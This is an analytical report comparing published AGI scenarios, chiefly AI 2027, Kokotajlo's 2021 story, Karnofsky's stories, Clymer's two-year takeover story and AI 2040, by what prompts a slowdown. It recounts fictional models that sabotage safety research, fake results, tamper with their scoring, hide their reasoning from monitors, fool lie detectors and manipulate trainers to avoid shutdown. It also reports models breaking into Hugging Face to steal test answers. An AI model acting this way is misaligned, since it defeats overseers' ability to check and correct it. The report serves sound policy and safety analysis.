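# What Prompts a Slowdown in Published AGI Scenarios Other Than AI 2027

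## What a slowdown trigger is and which scenarios are compared

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at most intellectual work, though some definitions are stricter than others. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), requires only human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. RAND, an American research organisation, requires the ability to perform any intellectual task that humans can.

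An AGI scenario is a story of how AGI might arrive and what follows. It names years and often months, puts figures on things like computing power, and shows companies and governments making decisions. The dates distinguish it from a general argument about risk. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* in August 2021, while at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He thought well of the "tales of doom" by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano but regretted that they gave no dates, durations or numbers. He wrote his own scenario one year at a time, starting with a history of 2022 and taking it as given when he wrote 2023.

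People write these stories for several reasons. Kokotajlo wrote his partly because working through a concrete example can teach the writer that something is more or less plausible than it had seemed. A story with dates is also easier to prove wrong in public than a vague one. Others use scenarios to test policies. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo went on to lead after working at OpenAI, recommends "scenario scrutiny", which means trying to write a detailed, believable story in which a proposal works. Its members think most AI policy proposals fail that test. Scenarios can also reach senior officials. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), US Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the project's first scenario.

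### Trigger, brake, warning shot, misalignment

A slowdown is a deliberate decision to delay, limit or halt the development or release of more capable AI. The trigger is the event or finding in the scenario that causes decision-makers to slow down. The brake is the measure they then take, such as a ban on release, a pause in training or a treaty.

In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that AI models at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. The break-in was a small case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, because OpenAI wanted the models to solve the problems themselves. It also fits the usual meaning of a warning shot, an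 AI incident that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to respond.

The break-in counts as a trigger only if it led someone to slow down AI development. It caused alarm inside and outside the AI companies, Fortune reported, and the companies wanted the government to impose rules that would bind all of them at once and verify that a slowdown was happening. A company that slowed down alone would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. But the request for a slowdown doesn't by itself make the break-in a trigger. If OpenAI had stopped training its next model because of the break-in, the break-in would have been the trigger, and the halt in training would have been the brake.

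### *AI 2027* as the point of comparison

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AGI scenario, was published on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which by September 2027 has handed most of its research to 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4. An older model, Agent-3, monitors Agent-4 and finds that its copies do better on some safety research when they run with added random noise, as if Agent-4 had been quietly sabotaging the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover when it has no reason to. Each sign could be innocent, but together they worry the safety researchers enough to write a memo. In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*, the public is furious, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The committee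 hears that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The scenario has two endings, each of which begins with a 6–4 committee vote. In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using Agent-4, OpenBrain's quick fixes fail, and in 2030 an AI descended from Agent-4's successor kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, it votes to slow down and reassess, and investigators soon find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

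### Five questions to ask of a scenario

Scenarios differ too much in length and cast to compare as wholes, so we compare them on five narrower questions. *AI 2027* provides a sample answer to each.

1. What do people see? It might be a test result, an intrusion or a death toll. In *AI 2027* it is a set of anomalies with no smoking gun among them, and that is the main argument against acting on it.

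2. Who sees it? A finding that stays inside a company can move only the people inside. OpenBrain's leaders have the memo in September and keep going. The government creates its committee only after the newspaper story.

3. Who decides? The safety team wants Agent-4 out of use from the start, but the team has no vote. The choice falls to a committee that casts ten.

4. Which brake do they use? The thing to watch is whether it applies to deployment, meaning release to users, or to internal development, meaning building and using the model inside the company. Early in 2027 OpenBrain withholds a model called Agent-2 from the public on grounds of danger, and uses it to speed up its own research. That restriction slows nothing down. After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain first cuts the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, so that they have to write to one another in English.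 The shutdown comes later, on stronger evidence.

5. How long does it hold? OpenBrain's replacement model is easier to read but weaker: it speeds up research about 20-fold, where Agent-4 managed 70-fold. The company loses its lead. By January 2028, though, it has a model roughly as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the setback lasts about three months. The United States and China consider a joint pause and agree on nothing, partly because neither trusts the available verification, the means of checking that the other side is keeping a deal.

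The last two questions are easy to neglect because a scenario can include a warning, a public outcry and a vote, and still end with a slowdown that restricts only public release or lasts only a few months.

### Three structures

What had already happened when somebody braked, if anybody did, sorts the stories into three structures.

A slowdown is evidence-driven if test results, research findings or a developer's own warning prompt it before serious harm occurs. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is evidence-driven, although public anger over the leak also helped decide the vote. In this kind of slowdown, the people deciding have to give up something valuable, usually a lead over a competitor, to avoid a danger that may not exist.

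A slowdown is crisis-driven if it follows harm that the public can see. In RAND's scenario "The Corked Bottle", for example, the world halts AGI development after a large-scale AI malfunction. Visible harm makes the danger harder to dispute, but the response then depends on whether enough people, institutions and working computers are left to mount one.

The remaining stories have no trigger, either because no sign appears or because nobody acts on the signs that do. The race ending of *AI 2027* is of this type, and it shows why the definition of a trigger has to include the decision. The committee has the same memo in both endings, but the memo leads to a slowdown only in the ending where two members change sides. In the race ending, OpenBrain patches over the finding.

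Rivalry between states can appear in any of the three. It is usually a reason not to slow down, as OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent is in *AI 2027*. It can also be a reason to slow down. In both endings of *AI 2027*, China wants a mutual slowdown because it fears falling hopelessly behind, but it fails to get one.

### The scenarios and what their authors wanted from them

The works to set beside *AI 2027* come from a handful of people and institutes, with quite different aims.

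- *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021) is Kokotajlo's attempt at the most realistic path he could write. He knew of no other story that was similarly detailed and clearly more plausible. It runs from 2022 to 2026 and stops short of AGI.

- Joshua Clymer (2025), in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years*, tells of a company whose model secretly acquires goals of its own. The story starts in early 2025. Clymer meant it as a nightmare, plausible enough to lose sleep over, and did not predict it.

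- CFG's *The future of AI* comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, which closed its text to new events in April 2025. It contains five scenarios with two endings each, ranging from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion. The purpose is to let policymakers test their policies against several futures.

- Pavel, Ke and colleagues, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, set out eight futures for RAND in 2025, "The Corked Bottle" among them. RAND offers them as help for decision-makers who have to assess what AGI could do to the balance of power.

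- RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are also planning aids, but people play them out. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on a scenario called Two Moonshots. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in another *Infinite Potential* report, describe four runs of Robot Insurgency, where participants play the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

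- CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* comes from work that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, hosted together with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office. It explores what different paths of AI development could mean for national and global security, and urges governments to act at once.

- The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), by six authors including Kokotajlo, has the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), announcing it, called it a recommendation and explicitly not a prediction. Without the deal, they think, superintelligence in that story would have arrived in 2030.

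These aims limit what readers can learn from the triggers. A trigger in a story shows what its author finds plausible or thinks readers should consider, not how often such an event would occur or would stop anybody.

CFG is unusually open about how it chose its scenarios. Its team began with nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI automates AI research, which allow 512 combinations. The team then removed combinations it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, it left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (models that anyone can download) circulate without large-scale misuse. CFG explains that it did this because misuse matters more for policy, not because its absence is unlikely. The team considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it. Counting how many of the ten endings contain a disaster would therefore measure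 little beyond CFG's sense of what officials should prepare for.

One of the factors that CFG set aside is a leading company crossing a danger threshold that should force it to pause under its own safety policy. This is close to a pure evidence-driven trigger. CFG treated it as a background cause and noted large uncertainty about whether the company would find a way to continue. A reader who saw only the finished scenarios could easily mistake this factor's absence from the core list for a judgement that it will not happen.

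The other works have similar problems. The plot of *AI 2027* depends on Agent-4 getting caught, yet Kokotajlo and colleagues say in a note that they find it very plausible that such scheming would go unnoticed. *AI 2040* forecasts the effects of the international deal but not the slowdown itself, because its authors do not expect governments to adopt the deal. Kokotajlo told Axios that recommending what would be good is still worthwhile, even to an audience that will probably not listen. In the RAND exercises, the designers choose the crisis in advance, so the runs can show something about how people respond to it but not how likely it is.

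In the preface to *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo raises another difficulty, that "most stories are written backwards." The author starts from an ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas reality runs from past to future. Slowdown triggers seem especially prone to this problem, because the writer needs something to interrupt the race if humanity is to survive, or needs every warning to fail if the story is to end in catastrophe.

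Even careful authors partly work backward from a chosen outcome. The web edition of *AI 2027* explains that the team wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then returned to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending around what seemed most likely to leave humans in control. The team therefore arrived at the memo and the leak by asking what would happen next, but wrote the vote to slow down with an outcome already in mind.

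The scenarios are also not independent of one another. Kokotajlo contributed to three of them, counting *AI 2027*. CFG drew on his 2021 story, exchanged ideas with the *AI 2027* team, and lists Kokotajlo, his co-author Eli Lifland, three people from CIGI and one from RAND among its outside experts. Gregory Smith is an author of all three RAND reports. If several scenarios share a trigger, that may be partly because their authors had been reading each other's drafts.

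## Evidence as the trigger: findings explained away and findings acted on

Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* before finishing the ending, so its warnings are less likely than most to fail just to serve the plot. They still fail, for a different reason each year from 2024 to 2026.

### The signs in *What 2026 looks like*

In *What 2026 looks like*, the big models in 2024 are still poor at acting on their own. Each output resembles a snap judgement, and when companies have a model write notes to itself so that it can reason for longer, it gets distracted and drifts into gibberish. The models are too limited to deceive anyone cleverly, so there are no obvious warning shots. They do misbehave, but people notice and correct it. In Kokotajlo's example, a company trains a chatbot to keep users engaged, measured by average conversation length, and the chatbot starts stalling. The company rewrites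 the reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training, and the problem goes away.

That is a real but harmless case of misalignment. Its main effect would be to lead a sensible engineer, after a few similar episodes, to conclude that unwanted goals show up early and are easy to remove. This is true of the chatbots of 2024, but the engineer would have learned nothing about a model that could hide what it was doing.

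In the scenario, safety researchers in 2025 ask models directly whether they are aligned and whether bigger versions would kill everyone. Models can by now play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts. This lets researchers ask a similar question, "will you betray me?", and compare the model's answer with what it then does. The models often lie, but nobody minds because they were trained to lie for the game.

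The researchers also build honeypots, situations where a model can seemingly profit from treachery. In some, models press "kill all humans" buttons or lie to people about how dangerous a proposed AI design is. In others, they say they are not aligned and explain how unaligned AI will soon kill everybody. The press runs excited stories, but the findings don't shock people, because one can just as well contrive situations where the models refuse to press the button or explain that Islam is true. Kokotajlo's narrator concludes that "AI behavior is whimsical bullshit" and that anyone can cherry-pick evidence for nearly any conclusion.

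By 2026, parties, companies and states have spent two years using AI to shift opinion. The internet has split into separate territories for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Various countries have rules against AI propaganda, but they are patchy and poorly enforced. Kokotajlo calls the American and many other Western governments "gears-locked" because their politicians are products of the same environment.

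In 2026, people also ask chatbots about their feelings and desires millions of times a day. The answers are worthless as evidence because chatbots are trained to give answers people like. If a chatbot offends some group and screenshots spread, the company adjusts the reward function and the training data until the answers are acceptable. This is the same easy fix used in 2024, but now it destroys information about what the models want. If anyone does know what they want, they can't convince others that they know.

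The published story stops there. In a note added after ChatGPT's release, Kokotajlo said that AI takes over in his unfinished draft for 2027. He had found the takeover hard to write and wanted to get the rest online. He disclosed this because he thought many readers who expected AGI to be decades away had found the story about right, without seeing that its events would, in real life, be strong evidence that something drastic was close. If he was right, those readers had missed much the same signs as the people in the story.

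### Why the findings persuade nobody

The people who dismiss a model's willingness to press the button are partly right. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo explains that he included the line about Islam in his forecast as a control group. If you can get a model to say that Islam is true, you can get it to say almost anything, so its willingness to press the button may not mean much.

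As an invented example, suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous goals. A determined researcher can get it to press the button 99% of the time if its goals are dangerous, and 95% of the time if it is merely suggestible. Learning that the researcher succeeded should raise your estimate from 10% to about 10.4%. Suppose instead that the model does something treacherous during ordinary work, without anyone prompting it to. If half of all models with dangerous goals would do this at some point, and only 1% of other models would, your estimate should rise from 10% to about 85%.

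To avoid the charge of cherry-picking, evidence therefore has to be hard to get from a harmless model. An incident in ordinary use qualifies because nobody set it up. A laboratory test can also qualify if its designers define failure beforehand, choose the situations at random and publish all the results, including refusals. They should also report how much persuasion the model needed. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had briefly tried his own control on ChatGPT and mostly succeeded, but only after a lot of coaxing. If a model needs long persuasion to endorse a religion but presses the button when first invited to, the religion result is no longer a reason to dismiss the button result.

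The contradictory results in the story are a good reason to doubt that the models have a settled wish to kill people, but the public also takes them as a reason to relax, and they are a poor one. If a model presses the button in some situations and refuses in others, its developers can't predict its behaviour, which is a problem as soon as somebody connects it to anything important. The researchers set out to find scheming and found unreliability, but nobody in the story treats the unreliability as a finding.

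The easy fix is harder to argue against, because it works in the case of the stalling chatbot. A company would need to see a fault that persists after an attempted repair. It could keep some of its tests out of training, retrain the model, and then run those tests to find out whether the behaviour has gone or only changed form. A recurring fault would also change the company's calculation, because it doesn't have to consider a delay while a patch takes an afternoon.

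A test result, however good, can prompt a slowdown only if some institution is able to act on it. There are two ways around a deadlocked government. The finding might call for a step that a single company can take without losing too much, or a rule set in advance might stop work automatically when a particular result appears. Kokotajlo's story has neither. But it also never shows the button experiments reaching a government. The deadlock grows out of propaganda, and readers have to infer that governments in that state would not act on safety research either.

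That inference is plausible, but the propaganda forecast behind it has done poorly so far. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and found 19 totally correct, with the impression that the technical predictions had done better than those about society. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing AI 2027* lists the rise in AI propaganda among the things that didn't happen. Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that he had basically missed on this, though he remains unsure how large the effect is and thinks it could be as big as he predicted without people realising. He did much better in forecasting that safety research would involve contrived tests of treachery, with confusing results and arguments over what they meant. Collier says these "certainly happened a lot in 2025". The 2021 story therefore gives a good account of why people discount laboratory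 evidence, but if governments can't act on such evidence, AI propaganda is probably not the reason.

### Karnofsky's company that carries on

In the 2021 story, the chatbots of 2024 are too simple to hide anything, so it leaves open what happens to the habit of quick fixes once models can hide things. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Karnofsky, 2023) addresses that question. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the story on his blog, Cold Takes. He uses a method he calls nearcasting, in which he assumes that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world, arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. He gives no dates, so this is an AGI scenario only in a loose sense, but he describes the reasoning inside a company more closely than most dated scenarios do.

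The story starts with customer-service models that give false information, advise customers on illegal acts or insult them. Companies recreate the conditions in which this happens and penalise the models for it. The problems become much rarer, and some people celebrate, saying that the market has taken care of safety because nobody can sell an unsafe product.

Later models do scientific research, and their faults are more serious. Some write up new algorithms with faked data, and people use the algorithms for a while before finding out that nothing has improved. Models told to make money steal it by breaking into other people's accounts. Others manipulate the emotions of the people training them, to get better ratings or to avoid being shut off. The companies respond as they did before, and again the incidents become rarer. In Karnofsky's scenario, the companies cannot see that the training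 has taught the models to avoid getting caught. A model that used to steal at every opportunity now looks for thefts that nobody will ever uncover, which requires planning much further ahead.

Karnofsky then stages an argument between two people, A and B, at a leading company that could soon build a model ten times the size of any other. A has a chart showing that concerning incidents fall sharply as models become more powerful, and argues that a big enough model should essentially never have one. B replies that the chart would look the same if the models were getting cleverer and more patient. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean for years because he concealed his doping so well. Even a steep decline in incidents therefore doesn't help distinguish an honest model from a skilled deceiver.

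B has little evidence to counter the chart. "Digital neuroscience", Karnofsky's name for reading what goes on inside a model, is still at an early stage. After about a week studying a model that had stolen money, the company's specialists couldn't explain how or why it had done so. A asks what evidence there is that the models are hiding something. B answers that this is backwards, and that the company should have evidence of safety before it goes on. Neither can produce the evidence the other wants, so the outcome depends on who has to prove their case, and in a company that is already moving ahead, that is whoever wants to stop.

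B's requests get smaller as the conversation goes on. B first asks the company not to build the bigger model yet, then to lobby the government to regulate all the companies at once, then to make its security good enough to keep out a foreign state's spies, and finally to spend a larger share of its budget on safety research. A turns down every request, nearly always on the grounds that a competitor or another country would get ahead. The last request would hardly amount to a slowdown, since it only involves moving some money and staff. If competition rules out even that, better test results alone are unlikely to bring about a pause.

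Digital neuroscience improves and produces better results. When researchers examine a randomly chosen AI system, it often appears to be seeking as much power as it can get without humans noticing. Random selection rules out the charge of cherry-picking, so many people insist instead that the readings are unreliable. Some point out that humans like power too and mostly don't seize it. Rival studies find the models perfectly safe. Some are by people who want to press on, some are merely sloppy, and some may be by people whom AIs have bribed.

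Public incidents follow. AIs inside a bank switch off its security system so that another AI can rob it, apparently by arrangement, and a party devoted to AI rights takes over a small country. Many people around the world now call for an immediate halt, while others answer that these are anomalies and their own country has to stay ahead. Karnofsky writes that it is too late by then, because in the time it takes to notice and diagnose one incident, the AI behind it has been replaced by a much better one.

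Some readers found this too convenient. One argued in the LessWrong discussion of *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* that developers could simply build in hard limits. A system that predicts share prices doesn't need to be able to hack, and if it did steal, the victims would notice and call the police. Karnofsky replied that such limits take time and effort. While AI is unreliable, people accept the extra work because they get nothing useful otherwise. Once it works well almost every time, they will be tempted to drop the checks, particularly if the AI is hiding the signs of risk. The reader's objection is strong for theft, which leaves a victim who can complain, but Karnofsky's argument is stronger for faked research, because the people it harms believe they have received something valuable.

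Another reader asked whether a company would have tests to determine when to pause or would just recognize the moment when it came. Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern. He wrote that people who think about the risks all the time should in theory be able to decide sensibly, but that in practice making a pause likely takes a lot of work beforehand, including work on safety standards. The story supports his point, since B thinks about the risks all the time and makes no progress.

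### From a finding to a decision in the success stories

Karnofsky also wrote two stories that end well, one with fairly gradual progress in AI and one with a more sudden jump. Both depend on many good choices by a leading company and a monitoring organisation, which he took from his earlier essays. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) introduces Magma, a fictional company with good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) adds IAIA, a fictional agency that monitors such projects and can censure dangerous ones or shut them down.

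Magma knows that it is close to transformative AI, so it has a reason to search for danger before anything goes wrong. If it already has a transformative system that it has not deployed, the system stays inside the company during the search. As one check, Karnofsky proposes training "watchdog" models to make the best case they can that another model is dangerous. Human auditors examine a random sample of these arguments in depth, and training then discourages the spurious ones. IAIA, which is outside the company, can act on a serious finding. The rules also apply to Magma's competitors, so A's favourite reply, that a less careful company would go ahead, is much weaker.

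Cold Takes compares such standards to the American Clean Air Act. Companies rarely delay a product voluntarily to cut pollution, but once the law requires it, cutting pollution becomes part of releasing the product. Progress in safety research would also help by making B's request less demanding. B could then ask for a minor change to the training procedure and a few extra tests, whereas before B could only ask for a halt until an experimental science matured. People will accept a small change on weaker evidence than they would want for a halt.

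Cherry-picking would be less of a problem for the button experiments of 2025 under these arrangements, because the auditors choose at random which arguments to examine and the watchdogs have to pass that examination. Magma would still be tempted by the easy fix of retraining the model until the alarms stopped. Unless it had also learned to read the model's internal workings, it would then know no more than A did with the chart. The missing institution is not an obstacle, but only because Karnofsky assumes that IAIA exists and has the power it needs. Governments as deadlocked as those in Kokotajlo's 2026 would probably not have set it up. The success stories explain well what a capable agency could do with evidence, but not how evidence could lead governments to create one.

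Karnofsky puts the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10% even in a world that handles the problem badly, and one route he imagines depends on evidence. Once somebody has safe AI at roughly human level, it can research threats on a large scale and might produce a demonstration of danger so decisive that policymakers agree to standards and monitoring. Because the demonstration comes from powerful AI that is already safe, it can protect the world from later systems but not from the first one.

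### A slowdown agreed in advance: *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has the institution that the 2021 story lacks. In Plan A, its recommended course, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, which the project describes as "only in the nick of time". The project doesn't expect the leader of the race to be far ahead or to slow down alone.

In *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure. The world then stops training new models for a time, probably with inspectors confirming that chips only run existing models. After long negotiations, training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, which requires all the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, stay private so that covert projects and terrorists can't simply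 copy them.

To make the arrangement reversible, each power builds its new data centres where the other could easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its own hardware before the rival could take it. The slowdown applies to internal development as well as release.

In Karnofsky's story, B needs proof to stop the company and never has enough. Evidence serves a different purpose in *AI 2040*, where training has already stopped and the governments have to agree on the terms for restarting it. After that, each government can see the others' research, and if one objects to something, they discuss it and may agree to ban it. Outside researchers can also repeat a disputed test on the model itself, which would make it harder for a company to dismiss a bad result as cherry-picked or to announce a fix that nobody else had checked.

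The slower pace also helps. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year." In Karnofsky's story, people diagnose each incident too late, because a better AI has already replaced the one involved. With ten times as long between models, they would have a fair chance of understanding one before having to deal with the next.

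Even so, the authors worry most about a harmful design that passes every safeguard. Transparency lets more people look for flaws, but they could all be relying on the same inadequate tests.

A permanent halt, which the authors call Plan S, would rely on tests even less. They have some sympathy for it, but object that it would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, perhaps into a worse race, and that a longer pause gives a secret project more time to succeed. Whether to prefer Plan A depends largely on how long a deal between the United States and China would last, and on whether building somewhat more capable AI early in the deal would help safety research more than it added to the danger. Someone who expected a stable deal and little help from stronger models should choose the halt.

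*AI 2040* says much less about what would make governments agree in the first place. In the scenario, reporters and voters keep pressing both presidential candidates on AI, and the candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that by 2028 political leaders seem to have adopted the AI safety community's worldview, perhaps because events forced them to. The reader also wondered why the government doesn't simply take over the companies, since it would have political motives to do so. *A short summary of AI 2040* defends the scenario's approach because it is hard to write a positive vision without assuming that someone makes the right decisions, but grants that the scenario leaves open how anyone would build and keep the political will.

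Kokotajlo has since suggested a more modest start. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox wrote up, he argues that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. He favours measures such as whistleblower protection and a limit on how companies use their computing power, for example 80% for serving customers and 20% for research and development. Such a limit slows internal development directly and applies even if no company has failed a test. Its supporters still have to persuade a legislature that the danger is real, but they can do so before any company has a finished model to defend.

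The Japanese site Timewell reports the authors' estimates as 3 to 15% for Plan A and 25 to 50% for Plan D, in which the United States races at full speed. Plan B is to sabotage China's efforts, and Plan C is to give up some of the American lead to work on safety. Plan C comes closest to what B wanted from A, and a finding could plausibly prompt it, since it needs no treaty. But Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, writes that nobody has publicly worked through any rival proposal as a scenario in nearly as much depth. Without such a scenario, it is hard to say what evidence would lead a company with a small lead to give some of it up.

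## Warnings that do not stop development in a two-year takeover story

Joshua Clymer's story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, published in February 2025, is about a company that refuses to give up any of its small lead. Its two closest American competitors are four months behind, and a Chinese competitor is seven months behind. Faggella says in *Where Human Civilization Might Crumble First*, a podcast interview about which institutions might fail first under pressure from AGI, that Clymer works on AI safety at Redwood Research and used to work at METR, which measures what AI systems can do.

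Clymer's characters get at least six warnings, while people in some other takeover stories get none. Governments respond with restrictions, but the work that creates the danger never stops. Another podcast episode, The Cognitive Revolution's *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*, includes a reading of the whole story and an interview with Clymer about it. In the reading, the company is called OpenMind and its model is called U3.

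### Warnings inside the company

OpenMind trains U3 by giving it programming and mathematics problems and reinforcing the reasoning that leads to good answers. By October 2025, U3 writes almost all of the company's code. U3 also runs most of its experiments without being asked, and the staff skim about 1% of these at most.

The researchers catch U3 cheating. It fakes an impressive plot of its progress on a research question, and it tampers with the machines that calculate its score when they give it the chance. They spend several months training it until this behaviour stops. The same quick fix worked on Kokotajlo's stalling chatbot, but U3 can plan. Some of the researchers worry that it has only learned to behave while they are watching. They can't tell, and the visible cheating has stopped, so OpenMind continues development.

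OpenMind has also made U3 harder to check. Earlier models reasoned in written notes that people could read. On complex tasks the notes accumulate until they are not much use, so the company trains U3 to reason in vectors, long lists of numbers that it passes to itself. The researchers' tools occasionally pick out a vague idea from them, such as "grocery store". Keeping the notes would have slowed development modestly, because a model with readable reasoning would have been weaker. OpenBrain accepts a similar loss in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. In Clymer's story, other companies are making the same change as OpenMind, so a company that kept the notes would fall behind.

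Over lunch, some of the safety staff discuss an argument that U3's goals may have changed without anyone noticing. If each step of reasoning has a small chance of turning good goals into bad ones, and bad goals persist, a model that reasons for long enough will almost certainly end up with bad goals. If the chance at each step is p, the chance that the change has happened after n steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For example, a hypothetical chance of one in a million per step gives a chance of about 63% after a million steps and 95% after three million.

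The assumption that bad goals persist matters a lot. If training instead corrected bad goals, and at each step a correction were ten times as likely as a change for the worse, the model would have bad goals only about 9% of the time in the long run. But training can correct only what shows up in the model's behaviour, and U3 hides its thoughts because revealing them would lead to correction.

The worried employees are right, but they have no measurements to support their argument. When engineers question U3, it tells them that it can easily control its thoughts and gives a speech about its love for humanity. The company's lie detectors, which had shown some sign of working, detect no deception. This weakens the safety staff's case, because anyone who wants to continue can now point to a test that U3 has passed. Clymer sums up the company's plan as all gas and no brake, and with competitors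 four months behind, the staff have little time to persuade anybody.

### Warnings in public

In late 2025, a whistleblower's account leads to a headline that OpenMind is building an uncontrollable, godlike AI. Some readers take it for a conspiracy theory, one of many circulating now that armed guards surround the company's data centres. Officials promise to keep the AI contained.

In the interview, Clymer says he expects real whistleblowers to come forward but doesn't know how much effect they would have, which he thinks depends on what they report. If they say only that AI is powerful and they are scared, many people will dismiss them as people who were already doomers, and some will conclude that the country should go faster. He thinks people would react much more strongly to a report that AI agents had taken over a company's research computers and forced it to clean them up. The leaked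 memo in *AI 2027*, which leads to a government committee, is closer to the second kind of report because it describes specific anomalies in a particular model. OpenMind's whistleblower speaks up some months before U3 takes over any computers, and nobody at the company can leak the takeover because nobody there knows about it.

Another headline reports that someone has caught an AI agent hacking a rival company's computers. This is probably the closest the story comes to a warning shot. It makes the public more uneasy, but Clymer describes no investigation or change of policy.

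In April 2026, 10,000 people protest in Washington with signs that read "AI for who?" OpenMind has released Nova, an assistant that can replace nearly any office worker, and in the first month 5% of employees at major software companies have lost their jobs. Politicians promise help for the unemployed. In private, officials are preoccupied with beating China, and the president scraps permit requirements so that companies can build data centres faster. Nobody disputes the job losses, but the government could satisfy the protesters by restricting what OpenMind sells and paying people who lose their jobs, without doing anything about U3.

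The last warning comes from other AI systems. Some aligned ones claim that OpenMind's lie detectors don't work, and one built by a competitor accuses U3 of being misaligned. Officials dismiss this because they think companies that are behind have every reason to call the leader reckless, the science is debatable, and America must win.

The officials have a point about motives. A competitor would benefit from a slowdown at OpenMind whether or not U3 was dangerous, so the accusation alone is weak evidence. But a neutral laboratory should be able to check the claim that the lie detectors don't work by training a model to lie and seeing whether the detectors catch it. Nobody in the story orders such a test, though it would be far less disruptive than a pause and wouldn't require officials to trust the competitor.

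### What the restrictions leave running

By February 2026, a presidential order forbids companies from creating AI that can compete with humans unless they have appropriate safeguards. The National Security Agency must test the companies' security by attacking it, and government employees must join the teams that monitor training runs. That spring, the United States and China agree not to deploy AI much more capable than Nova, except in the military and some small-scale research.

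The order sets conditions for training inside the company, but OpenMind can meet them without stopping. The security tests are meant largely to keep foreign governments from stealing the model, which is a real danger in the story but separate from the danger of the model's own goals. The government's observers might have helped if they had brought their own means of checking U3, but they appear to have only OpenMind's, including the lie detectors.

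The greater secrecy may even make a slowdown less likely. To protect its algorithms, OpenMind moves its most advanced work into a classified division of fewer than 20 people, whom the NSA watches closely. Many engineers used to share their worries at lunch, but now only a handful of people could notice something wrong, and telling anybody would be much riskier for them.

The agreement with China limits release but not internal development. Clymer gives two reasons for this: using vastly superhuman AI throughout the economy would be extremely disruptive, and each country can check to some extent whether the other has done it. Neither reason has much to do with misalignment. The agreement counts as a slowdown, triggered by the prospect of economic upheaval. It addresses the protesters' problem, but U3 keeps working inside OpenMind. CFG's scenario "Diplomacy" also includes a ban on deployment.

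A limit on release could slow research indirectly by cutting a company's income. But in this story OpenMind can keep selling Nova, which does office work five times as fast as most remote employees at a hundredth of the cost. A stricter limit might also free computing power, because chips that don't serve customers can run experiments. Whether it slowed research would depend on whether the company was shorter of money or chips.

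The two governments make an emergency treaty only after U3 has used forged intelligence to start a war between them and has released a biological weapon. Hospitals around the world are filling up, and the treaty is directed at the pandemic and whoever may be behind it. Clymer mentions no limits on AI in the treaty. Any limits would have come several months too late, because copies of U3 are already running in other countries and on computers of their own.

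### The same gap in real rules

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a company's internal use of its models as "upstream" of release, because companies use their best models to build the next ones. A model used internally may also have fewer restrictions than the public version. It may follow any instruction, change the company's code and start training runs. Outsiders have no user complaints or independent tests to learn from.

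Companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). U3 goes from 10 times the speed of a top researcher to 100 times in roughly that time.

Existing law covers this period unevenly. The EU's AI Act doesn't clearly say that it applies to internal models, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that research and testing before a company starts using a model internally arguably fall outside it. California's law covers internal use and requires companies to send the state confidential risk summaries, but Kwon and Casper point out that the state doesn't get the underlying test data and can't independently verify the summaries. In late 2025, OpenMind could have honestly reported in its summary that its lie detectors had raised no alarms.

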